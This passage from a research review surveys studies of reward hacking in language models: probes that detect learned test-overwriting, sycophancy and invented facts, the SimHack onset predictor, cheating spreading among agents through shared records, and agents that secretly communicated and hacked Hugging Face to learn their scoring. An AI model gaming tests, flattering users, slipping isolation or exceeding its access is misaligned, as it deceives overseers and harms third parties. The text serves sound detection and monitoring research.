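Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) come closest to a direct transfer test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with exploitable rewards. In coding, it learned to overwrite the tests; in medical chat, to agree with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis; and in writing biographies, to invent facts. The coding and medical prompts contained text that created the loophole, but nothing told the model to exploit it.

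The detectors were probes, small networks that read the model's internal activations. Wong and colleagues trained one set on cheating from three earlier training runs and another on data from other sources. The table shows each probe's AUROC on learned cheating.

| Task | Trained on learned cheating | Trained on other data | Source of the other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 98% | 84% | Examples of deception, flattery and sandbagging |
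| Medical chat | 91% | 65% | Replies from models told to be sycophantic |
| Biographies | 92% | 68% | A labeled collection of invented facts |

The coding probe transferred best by AUROC, but it was weak at low false-positive rates. It caught 13% of the cheating at a false-positive rate of 0.8%, 51% at 9.6% and 88% at 39.7%. Wong and colleagues chose these thresholds to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own kind of data, so the third threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as planned. The medical probe caught 18% of sycophantic answers at a false-positive rate of 10.4%, not much better than flagging answers at random.

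The medical result comes closest to comparing staged with learned misbehavior, since both sets of examples show sycophancy. But the staged examples were not drawn from the same medical conversations, so the two sets differ in subject as well as in whether the sycophancy was staged or learned. The coding probe's training data contained no staged code cheating. To isolate the effect of staging, researchers would need to compare the same cheat on the same tasks, once produced on instruction and once learned from reward, and none of these studies did so.

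The scores in the second column may also be inflated. Those probes were tested on new examples from the same three training runs that supplied their training data, and the examples included answers from the model before training. If most of the honest answers came from that earlier model and most of the cheating from the trained ones, a probe could score well partly by recognizing which model had answered.

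Learned cheating can change as training continues. The biography probe trained on other data detected 68% of the cheating in a fixed collection, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during a later training run. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide its cheating.

Quan and colleagues trained a small language model to detect reward hacking on five collections and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. Average AUROC rose from 86% without training to 90%. When all six collections contributed to both training and testing, the AUROC was 99.7%, so a developer who tested only on familiar sources would have greatly overestimated how well the detector worked on new ones.

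The average also combines very different results. Training raised the AUROC from 88% to 94% on MALT and from 72% to 74% on TRACE, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short, prepared examples. The MALT result is encouraging because MALT contains natural cheating, but the misbehaving runs that the benchmark takes from it also include sabotage, most of which METR obtained by instructing models to produce it.

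A detector that works across different models may not work on cheating learned in different ways. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained one model to imitate the examples of cheating in School of Reward Hacks and another on ordinary instructions. They built a detector from these two models and tested it on others trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Its F1 scores ranged from 76% to 95%, measured against another language model's verdicts. Any cheating these models learned came from imitating prepared examples, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would recognize cheating learned from reward.

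### Predicting when cheating takes over

Developers can wait for learned cheating to appear and use it as training data, but by then they may have completed most of a training run. Gao and colleagues' curves describe how true reward declines under optimization. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of cheating, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers involve cheating.

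Deng and colleagues found that how often a model cheats at the start doesn't alone determine when it reaches this point. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of cheating by a constant. A model that starts at 1% and whose odds grow by 5% per step cheats half the time after about 94 steps. A model that starts at 0.1% but whose odds grow by 10% per step gets there after about 72. The growth rate depends on the training recipe, including the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled for each problem.

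Taking more samples per problem also makes a rare cheat more likely to appear during training. If a model cheats in 0.1% of its answers to a problem, the chance of seeing at least one cheat is 1.6% with 16 samples and 6.2% with 64. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that more samples per problem made the onset earlier.

SimHack doesn't simulate the language model itself. For every problem, it keeps track of the probabilities that an answer will be correct, cheat or do something else. It works as follows:

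1. Estimate the starting probabilities from the untrained model's answers.
2. Draw simulated answers for the problems scheduled at this step.
3. Update the probabilities according to those answers, then move to the next step.

In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α(B) · old probabilities + β(B),

where B is the batch of simulated answers. The factor α(B) strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β(B) adds new ones. Both can carry an effect from one problem to another, so a successful cheat on one can make cheating on others more likely. SimHack learns α and β from a few real training runs.

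Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset for eight unseen recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model, running 100 simulations for each recipe.

| Method | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method put all eight recipes in the right order. Even five real runs poorly predicted the onset in five others with the same recipe, because the onset varies so much by chance. Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose a better order for the problems, which nearly doubled the time before cheating took over in real training runs.

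These predictions cover only cheating that a detector can already recognize. If the detector mistakes a new cheat for a correct answer, SimHack counts it as correct and may predict a safe run. The real runs used to fit SimHack also drew on the same pool of problems as the runs it predicted, and the whole study used only two known loopholes. The results show that the dynamics of familiar cheating transfer from a small model to a larger one, but not that SimHack could predict an unfamiliar kind.

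### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's incentives can change after training too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on released models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking a stated rule.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

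The agents responded partly to what they thought would count as success. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents who weren't told this and worked in teams with an empty record cheated in only 4 of 68. Agents also copied the same cheat much less often when the record marked it as rejected. But agents can also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass the test, so permission can't explain all of the copying.

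Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied staged cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Some unidentified difference between the two kinds of cheat therefore affected the agents. An experiment that used only the staged cheats would have underestimated how easily cheating spreads.

Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the rate stayed at 12%. A developer who tested agents only one at a time could badly underestimate how often a team would cheat.

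Detection did not reliably stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

The most serious example of cheating by a group of agents happened without staging in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers, but Wong and colleagues describe the purpose as retrieving the answer key.

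The 700 agents were in contact with one another and pursued a common goal, so their transcripts are far from 700 independent examples, much as tens of thousands of fuzzer crashes came from about nine faults. A monitor trained on the transcripts might learn the details of this one attack.

OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor during deployment. METR's account of the break-in is consistent with reward-seeking, although an agent can try to find out its scoring rules without having learned a general habit of pursuing reward. Transcripts written on request may contain the same commands as a reward-seeking agent's, but they can't show how such an agent would behave if it believed it had a different grader.

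Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar problem with its own tests. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests aimed at the behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that, like Jose and Stastny's wrong tests, an agent cannot solve within the permitted limits. The exercise can show whether a new model cheats under that pressure, but the Go experiments are a reason for caution, because programs that resisted stored attacks still lost to new ones.
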